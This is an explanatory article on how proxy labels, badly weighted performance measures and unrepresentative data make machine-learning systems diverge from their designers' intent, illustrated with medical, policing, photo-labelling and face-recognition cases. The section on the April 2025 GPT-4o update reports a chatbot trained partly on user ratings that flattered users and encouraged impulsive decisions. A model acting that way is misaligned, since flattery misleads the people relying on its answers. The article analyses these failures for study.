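# How poor performance measures and unrepresentative training data make machine-learning systems act against their designers' intent

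## Performance measures, training data and designer intent

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with programs that improve from examples, rather than following rules a programmer has written out in full. In face recognition, for instance, an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the names attached to a large collection of photographs. Organisations use such systems to recognise faces and objects, transcribe speech, read medical scans and rank job applicants. The designers control a system's behaviour only indirectly, by choosing the examples and the number the procedure uses to tell better answers from worse. Designer intent is what they wanted the system to do in use, whether or not anybody wrote it down, and either choice can fail to reflect it.

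The standard definition of learning comes from a 1997 textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Given a class of tasks T, a body of experience E and a performance measure P, a program learns if "its performance at tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with experience E". In Mitchell's example of a program that learns to play checkers, P can be the share of games won, which closely fits the designers' intent because they want the program to win. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) observe in *Alignment of Language Agents* that a win or a loss is a simple signal that a program can compute correctly, but that for most other tasks designers use something easier to measure than what they want.

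The definition leaves out what the designers want. Enni and Assent (2021) point out in *Learning by Design* that someone has to specify T, E and P before any learning can happen, and that doing so turns the loose idea of learning into the optimisation problem of raising P given more E. Apart from the choice of model type, which also favours some patterns over others, designers convey their intent to the system through E and P. An aim that neither E nor P captures has little influence on the result. Kenton and colleagues use "misspecification" to mean the gap between what a designer intended and what the designer implemented.

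### Training, held-out tests and external validation

In the most common kind of machine learning, each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as a name or a diagnosis. The system is a function f with many adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes those numbers so as to reduce a loss, which is a score of how bad an answer is. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the aim as finding the f with the smallest expected loss over the training data. With D for the distribution of those data and J for the loss on a single example, that quantity is

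$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,J(f(x),y)\,]$$

The simplest J is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss equals the error rate. The formula can fail to reflect the designers' intent in two places: J, which is part of the performance measure, and D, the data.

Designers usually divide their data at random into three parts. They train on the largest part, use the second (the validation data) to compare candidate versions of the system and choose the best, and then measure the chosen version on the third, which they have not used before. This last step, the held-out test, catches a system that has merely memorised its training examples, because memorised answers do not help with new ones.

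A held-out test catches few flaws in the training data or the performance measure. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they have the same gaps and coincidences, and the designers score them with the same measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its performance fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned the shapes' positions and ignored what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since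 the moons were smaller), and all three score highly on a held-out test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem that many different models can reach a low loss on both training and held-out data, but some of them then do poorly elsewhere.

External validation means testing on data from another place, time or population. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. This shortcut raises the system's score on held-out scans from the original hospitals.

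External validation can also miss a fault in the performance measure (P). If the second hospital records the same inadequate label, or its staff score the system by the same inadequate measure, the system can pass there as well. New data can expose a fault in the training data (E), but somebody has to measure something different to find a fault in P.

### Three ways a measure goes wrong

Designers often cannot record what they care about, so they use a proxy label, a quantity that somebody has already recorded. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of arrests in place of crimes, prescriptions for pain medication in place of pain, and grade point average in place of success as a student. How much this matters depends on the errors in the proxy. Purely random errors cancel out given enough data, so the system learns roughly what it would have learned from correct labels, but more data does not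 remove errors that differ between groups. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, the same amount of crime produces more arrests there. A system that predicts arrests will then give that neighbourhood's residents higher risk scores, and those scores will be good predictions when measured against arrests.

**The measure weighs errors wrongly.** A system that answers yes or no can miss a real case or flag someone who doesn't have the condition. Most such systems compute a score and report a positive finding when it exceeds a threshold that the designers set. The true positive rate is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either. The table shows an invented screening programme for melanoma, a dangerous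 skin cancer, in which 20 of 1,000 people have the disease.

| Rule | Melanomas flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 980) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag anyone | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Flag scores above 0.5 | 12 | 49 | 60% | 5% | 94.3% |
| Flag scores above 0.2 | 18 | 196 | 90% | 20% | 80.2% |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, ranks the three rules in exactly the wrong order for finding melanomas. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give the example of a skin cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy, when melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that always answered "no" could score about as well. Accuracy misleads here partly because the disease is rare and partly because a missed cancer and a false alarm count the same.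 One remedy is to multiply the penalty for one kind of error by some factor. In the table, the lower threshold finds six more melanomas but raises 147 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed melanoma counts for more than 24.5 false alarms. Such weights also determine where the best threshold lies. Statistics cannot supply the factor, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that choosing one presumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. They also note that the acceptable performance depends on the system's job. A system that replaces a dermatologist's check-up has to perform better than one that helps a general practitioner decide whom to refer.

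Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group because it averages over all cases. Suppose a test cohort has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and a system errs on 1% of group A and 30% of group B. It makes 9 errors in A and 30 in B, so its overall accuracy is 96.1%. If engineers find a change that halves the error rate in B to 15% but raises the rate in A to 3%, the total rises from 39 errors to 42 and accuracy drops to 95.8%. A team that selects by overall accuracy will reject the change. If the training data have the same mix, minimizing average loss also favors group A during training, since nine tenths of the examples come from A. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports each group separately, would show that the original system's accuracy is 99% for A and 70% for B. The lower figure is its worst-group accuracy.

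### Three ways data go wrong

A group can be rare in the training data even when sampling is flawless. A group that makes up 5% of the population makes up about 5% of a fair sample, and Suresh and Guttag expect a less robust model for that group as a result. Careless sampling makes the problem worse. For example, data collected through smartphone apps underrepresent older people and people on low incomes, who are less likely to own a smartphone.

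How rare a group is in the training data does not alone determine how badly it fares, though. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets, left the test data alone, and measured the gap in true positive rate between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. In most of the datasets, removing the disadvantaged group from training changed the gap little. The largest increase was in Adult, a dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, where removing women widened the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21. Keeping the women but labelling a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners was enough to produce the same gap. On a set of chest X-rays, removing women raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while changing all their positive labels to negative raised it to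 0.48.

These results are a reason not to blame every disparity on missing examples, but they do not show that missing examples are harmless. Five of the seven datasets were tables of facts about people. In such data, a rule learned from one group may carry over fairly well to another, but it may not do so with faces or voices.

Training data may contain no examples of a group or condition that a system will have to handle. Suresh and Guttag mention using data from Boston in Indianapolis, and using thirty-year-old data from Boston in Boston today. Medical records may cover only the patients whom doctors thought ill enough for further tests, which leaves out the mild cases. Any such difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use is called distribution shift. Designers can give extra weight in training to the few examples of a rare group, but they cannot do this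 for a group with no examples, where the system's behavior depends on how it happens to extend patterns from the rest of the data.

The way training data is collected can accidentally link a cue to a label, even when the data may contain plenty of examples of every group. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a system can score well by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues report that such systems fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and that one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A link that holds in the training data but not reliably in use is called a spurious correlation. More photographs from the same source repeat the same coincidence, and the researchers find that opportunities for shortcuts persist even in very large datasets. Designers need examples that break the link. Enni and Assent describe the ideal as training data diverse enough to rule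 out every model except the ones that work as intended.

### Two meanings of "representative"

The usual advice to designers is to collect representative data, but Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found that people who give or follow this advice mean different things by "representative". In one sense, which they call reflection, the sample has the same proportions as the population, so a group with 10% of the people supplies 10% of the examples. In the other, coverage, the sample includes every relevant part of the population, but the proportions need not match. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) treats coverage as a minimum count per category, so if the minimum is 200, a category with 150 samples falls short. Coverage is most even when every group has the same number of examples. One measure of evenness is the entropy $-\sum s_i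 \log_2 s_i$, where $s_i$ is the share of group i. A sample with 900 people in one group and 100 in another has an entropy of 0.47, while a sample with 500 in each has an entropy of 1, the maximum for two groups.

The imagined system's accuracy falls from 96.1% on the proportional cohort to 84.5% when the same system is tested on 500 people from each group. The proportional cohort gives the better estimate of how often the system will err across the whole population, but the equal cohort gives a more precise estimate for group B, whose 30% error rate has a margin of roughly nine percentage points either way with 100 people and four with 500. Suresh and Guttag think that a single model for diabetic complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group, even with equal representation, because HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differs in complex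 ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes.

A proportional sample also fits the designers' intent only if they want to reproduce the population as it is. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have reflected that proportion, but Google changed its results to show more women.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that presented new datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. They found that 61% appealed to coverage when describing their data and 14% appealed to the miniature, while ten papers simply asserted that their data were representative. The European Union's AI Act is no more exact in Recital 67, which calls for "sufficiently representative" training, validation and test data (reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). *Statistical and Structural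 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that the negotiated draft of the Act does not legally define sufficiency and so leaves the companies that provide the systems to judge it.

A designer who has settled on one meaning must still decide which groups to count. A test cohort can match the population by sex and by ethnicity and still contain the wrong proportion of black women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that matching on every combination of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis takes a very large dataset, so developers often match each property separately and overlook the combinations.

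### When both faults occur together

Faults in the measure and faults in the data often occur together, because test data tend to come from the same kinds of source as training data. Suresh and Guttag cite Adience and IJB-A, two collections of photographs that developers used to compare face analysis systems. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A. A system that was wrong on every image of a dark-skinned woman in IJB-A and right on all the others would have scored 95.6%. Suresh and Guttag judge that a shortage of such faces in the training data probably caused commercial systems' poor results on dark-skinned women, and that the benchmarks then failed to penalise those results.

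The two faults need different repairs, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a system for rating job candidates that does well by its performance measure but rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates and the new records carry the same prejudice as the old.

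Even if the arrest predictor forecast every arrest correctly, in each group and in a new city as well as the original one, a police department that wanted to know where crime happens would learn only where its officers make arrests.

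## Reported incidents and studies of systems in use

### The tank story

The most often repeated example of a spurious correlation in training data probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network (a program of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths are adjusted during training) to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network perfectly sorts both the training photographs and others the researchers kept back, but does no better than guessing on a new set. Somebody then notices that the original photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

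The writer Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they disagree on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network relies on cloud, the angle of the shadows, or how the film was developed. The oldest printed version that Branwen quotes in full comes from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two prominent critics of artificial intelligence, who called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year without that word. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman considered a widely reused collection of military images as the source but ruled it out because of the 1992 article.

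Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford did build a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, in 1962 and 1963, and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in a 2013 email that he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He said after the talk that one picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anybody had checked. Branwen suspects that Fredkin was talking about Kanal's network and that people who repeated his suggestion turned it into a finding. If so, the suggestion was probably wrong, because a 1962 report from Kanal's group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness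 from the images.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. A blog post a year later presented the flaw as an accident.

Branwen concludes that flawed datasets seldom make systems useless in practice, because if they often did, people who warn about the problem would cite real cases. Engineers now routinely even out the brightness of training images or vary it at random, which makes brightness a poor shortcut. This is a good argument about brightness, but it does not cover cues that survive such processing, like the metal token in the X-ray scans that Geirhos and colleagues describe.

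### Google Photos

In May 2015, Google released Photos, an application that labels users' pictures and lets them search by subject. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports that a couple of months later the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised. According to a press report from that July, reposted as Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015), the company said it had fixed the problem and was still working out the cause.

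Nobody disputes the error, but there is little evidence about its cause. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times in 2023 that the company had put too few photographs of Black people in its training data. Their account is plausible. Google could have tested it by retraining the system with more such photographs and counting the errors again, but it has not published such a test.

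The performance measure may also have contributed. If Google's measure counted all wrong labels equally, labeling a person a gorilla lowered the score no more than confusing two breeds of dog. A team could then have approved the system even if its test photographs included many Black people.

Google's lasting fix was to stop the application from using the label "gorilla". In a 2018 report by the magazine Wired, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson confirmed that Google had blocked the label after the incident and that "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" were blocked too. Like the rule in the melanoma table that never flags anyone, the fix has a false positive rate and a true positive rate of zero for gorillas. This may be a reasonable trade for a photo application, as few users have pictures of gorillas and labelling a person as one is deeply offensive. The underlying model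 may still confuse the two. Wired also found that a search for "African american" returned only a picture of grazing antelope, and that "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men of any race.

The New York Times tested photo apps again in 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app could not find primates either. The AI Incident Database's *Apparent Failure to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software* adds that Microsoft OneDrive failed to identify any animals and that Amazon Photos applied its labels too broadly. An outside test cannot distinguish a deliberate block from a failure to recognise primates, although Google had confirmed its block.

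The 2023 test results may no longer apply to the product. Google has since rebuilt the search to accept everyday language and added a version that runs on its Gemini models. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (March 2026) reported that users would get a simple switch back to the classic search. *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page by the Museum of Failure, an exhibition of failed products, reports that the block is still in place "nearly a decade later" but describes no test.

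### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI found that it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

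OpenAI refines its chat models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The combined reward is the performance measure. For one update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is a proxy label, because users give it to answers that please them as well as answers that help them.

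A hypothetical example shows how adding user ratings to the reward can change what a model learns. Suppose the older signals score a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the older signals have weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third, even though the older signals have not changed. OpenAI similarly judged that the changes in its update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

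OpenAI's checks before release had a similar gap, as they did not include a test for flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favourable. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since flattery can make them like it more.

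OpenAI could inspect its own training runs, so its account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess about Google Photos, although the company was explaining its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI thought the changes might have done harm only in combination. It did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up signal, so it is unknown how much the signal contributed.

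### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. They used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals in 23 US states, training a program on 9,847 of the patients and testing it on the other 4,352. The program produced rules that a doctor could read, such as one that classed patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood.

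The researchers took unusual care over the performance measure. Classifying a patient who then dies as low risk is much worse than classifying a survivor as high risk, so they tried a range of penalty factors for the first error and selected a new set of rules for each. These are four of their seventeen results on the held-out patients, of whom 451 died.

| Penalty factor | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Share of them who survived | Accuracy |
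|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 | 97.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 | 99.0% | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 | 1 | 99.7% | 16.9% |

The doctors in the project wanted about 99% of the low-risk group to survive, which requires a factor of 30. Of the 451 patients who died, the most accurate rules put 422 in the low-risk group.

No penalty factor could correct the data, which covered only hospital patients. The label recorded who died after hospital treatment, but the doctors wanted to know who would die at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model on these records and acknowledged that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home.

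Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so, the researchers explain, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

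The records could therefore be perfectly accurate and still teach the wrong lesson. A model trained on them estimates

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, the care that doctors usually gave})$$

whereas a doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, treatment at home})$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die in hospital, and that 5% of those with asthma die with intensive care but 20% would die without it. The model correctly predicts 5% for asthma patients. If doctors rely on that prediction and send them home, the patients lose intensive care and their risk rises to 20%. A held-out test would not reveal this problem, because the held-out asthma patients also had intensive care. External validation at another hospital that treats asthma the same way would not reveal it either.

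Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the designers want. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for actuarial use, since an insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care. He said it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The 1995 paper lists asthma among the patient attributes but does not mention the rule, so the story of its discovery comes from Caruana, who worked on the project. In 2015, he and his colleagues reanalysed the same 14,199 patients with a new kind of model and found the pattern again. The explanation for the pattern, however, rests on expert opinion. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls the project's doctors saying that patients with asthma had "probably" gone straight into hospital or intensive care. In slides from 2017 (*Transparent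 ML*), he adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner when they fall ill. Both explanations support the same warning against sending such patients home, but the researchers did not measure how much each contributed.

After this discovery, the researchers decided not to try their most accurate models, which were neural networks, on patients. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each finding. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The researchers could have removed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not see what other patterns of the same kind the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant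 women might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and the networks could then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues looked for such patterns with a model that gives each finding its own editable curve. Its AUC was slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspect the same cause. The risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for a common blood test of kidney function, apparently because doctors do not order it for people who look healthy. The researchers warn that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing a finding and retraining the model would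 change the curves of related findings. Deleting asthma might therefore leave part of its effect in another variable, such as wheezing.

A trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random would answer the doctors' question directly, but Cooper and colleagues judged it unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later study, used data on 2,287 patients, some of them treated outside hospital. It also replaced death with a broader label, "dire outcome", which covered severe complications and emergency admissions to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. A patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure now counted as having a dire outcome, so effective treatment hid less of the patients' risk. But doctors had still decided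 who went home, and sicker patients were more likely to stay in hospital.

The researchers did not use the neural networks on patients, so no one was harmed, and the number of people the asthma pattern would have hurt is unknown.

### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors' decisions can also get into a model's inputs and make its predictions look more useful than they are. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that warns hospital staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives in sepsis cases. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had published much about how well it worked.

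*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) reports an independent test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified just 183 sepsis patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time and for whom an alert could therefore have made the most difference.

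Epic replied that the study ignored the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before they use the model. A different threshold would change the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC, which is calculated by comparing patients' scores with each other, not with a threshold.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come partly from distribution shift between Epic's training data and Michigan's patients. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently, so part of the gap may come from the label. The timing of predictions could also contribute, because the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. A score that rises after the order will look accurate in an evaluation, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

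Kamran and colleagues tested the timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using about 77,000 stays at the same medical centre. When they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was about 0.62. When they also left out predictions made after staff had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing. This is strong evidence that much of the model's apparent skill at this hospital came from what the doctors had already done. The usual performance measure, an AUC that covers the whole stay, has the weakness of counting late warnings as fully as early ones.

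Epic released a revised model in 2022. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The Michigan results cover only the earlier version. Training on local data reduces distribution shift, but a hospital would still have to check how many alerts arrive before doctors have noticed the sepsis.

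### Predicting cost in place of health need

The study with the firmest evidence about a cause concerns a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex health problems more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the risk scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital. They also had the patients' medical records and insurance claims, so they could compare each score with the patient's actual health.

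Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for extra care, and at that level Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients (an average of about 4.8 compared with 3.8). They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes control and kidney function. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The editors of *Science* wrote in their summary of the article that the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

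The algorithm's developers trained it to predict patients' medical costs for the next year, which they used as a proxy for health need. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so checking the predictions separately by race would have found little wrong. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because people with worse access to care, or less trust in it, generate fewer bills. The algorithm therefore gave a Black patient the same score as a healthier white patient whose care cost the same.

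To check that the label was responsible, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model, 21.0% under the avoidable-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The choice of label therefore caused the difference. Collecting more records of Black patients would not have had the same effect, because the new records would have contained the same low costs.

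The researchers took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The study's count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy label, because doctors have to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. The measurements of blood pressure and kidney function support the same conclusion, but patients have to attend appointments for those too. The researchers also measured who qualified for extra care but not what happened to the people who missed it, so how many became sicker as a result is unknown.

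### How common such failures are

Counts of entries in incident collections are a poor guide to how often systems fail in these ways. The AI Incident Database lists the tank story as Incident 29, although one of the reports attached to the entry is Branwen's essay arguing that the events probably never happened. The gorilla labels are Incident 16 and the later failure of several companies' applications to find primates is Incident 587, so Google's error and the consequences of its fix are counted separately. The database also does not record how many systems were in use without trouble, so it cannot be used on its own to calculate a failure rate.

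Incident counts are also skewed towards errors that people can see. Alciné could see the label on his own photographs, and ChatGPT's users could read the flattery. Patients whom the care-management algorithm ranked too low saw nothing unusual, because hospitals do not normally tell patients about a programme they have not been offered. Obermeyer and colleagues needed scores, bills and medical records for almost 50,000 people to find the pattern. A person whom police arrest after a false face-recognition match will know that something is wrong but may never learn that software was involved. To measure an error rate, researchers have to run a system on a known group of people and count its mistakes.

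## Face recognition tested on chosen groups of people

A test cohort for face recognition is a set of people whose identities the researchers already know. They recruit people or collect photographs, record each person's sex, age and ethnicity or skin type, run the system on the pictures and count the errors in each group. They usually aim for groups of similar size, to get a precise error rate for each.

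Face recognition tests count different errors for different tasks. A classifier puts each face into a category, such as male or female. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares one picture with every picture in a database. A developer's software can do well at one task and badly at another.

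### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made error gaps in face analysis widely known. It tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese supplier Face++. Existing photograph collections contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. Women with darker skin made up about 21% of the new collection, a far larger share than in IJB-A.

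Microsoft's program was wrong on 6.3% of all the portraits, but on 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, and no program exceeded 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. Error rates by skin type alone or by sex alone would have understated the problem. Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so nearly all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women.

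Poor photographs may explain the higher error rates for darker-skinned women, since the portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had portraits of comparable resolution and members with a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. They could not examine the companies' training data. A repeat audit a year later found much lower error rates for darker-skinned women, so the companies were able to reduce the gap, whatever its cause. The programs only guessed a person's sex, so these figures don't measure how often they would fail to recognise individuals.

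### NIST's tests of matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its 2019 report on demographic differences covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

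False positive rates varied much more between groups than rates of failure to match two pictures of the same person, which usually varied by a factor of less than three. In one-to-one matching of good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. For many algorithms, the highest rate was between ten and a hundred times the lowest. Women had more false positives than men. Some one-to-many algorithms showed no measurable gap in false positives between groups, so large gaps were common in 2019 but avoidable.

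NIST's report of 1 September 2026 on one-to-one matching shows the same ordering in newer software. According to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), West Africans had the largest disparity of any regional group for 97.3% of the algorithms, women had a larger disparity than men for 98.8%, and people aged 65 to 99 had the largest disparity of any age group for 98.2%. Eastern Europeans had the smallest regional disparity for 86.9%.

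NIST now also summarises the unevenness with a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when all groups have the same error rate and rises towards one as errors concentrate in fewer groups. With the threshold set to allow three false matches in 10,000 comparisons, the median algorithm had a coefficient of 0.62 and the most even one 0.25. Accuracy did not predict evenness. SenseTime's latest version, which had just moved into the leading group on three of the accuracy tests, had a coefficient of 0.73, worse than the median. An agency that chooses software by accuracy alone can therefore buy one of the less even products. The coefficient does not measure how many people an algorithm harms, though, since it can be high even when every group's error rate is tiny.

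### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

Police forces across the United Kingdom can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and the software returns the photographs that resemble it most. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because the search happens after the event. Since 2021 the search has used an algorithm from Cognitec. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute.

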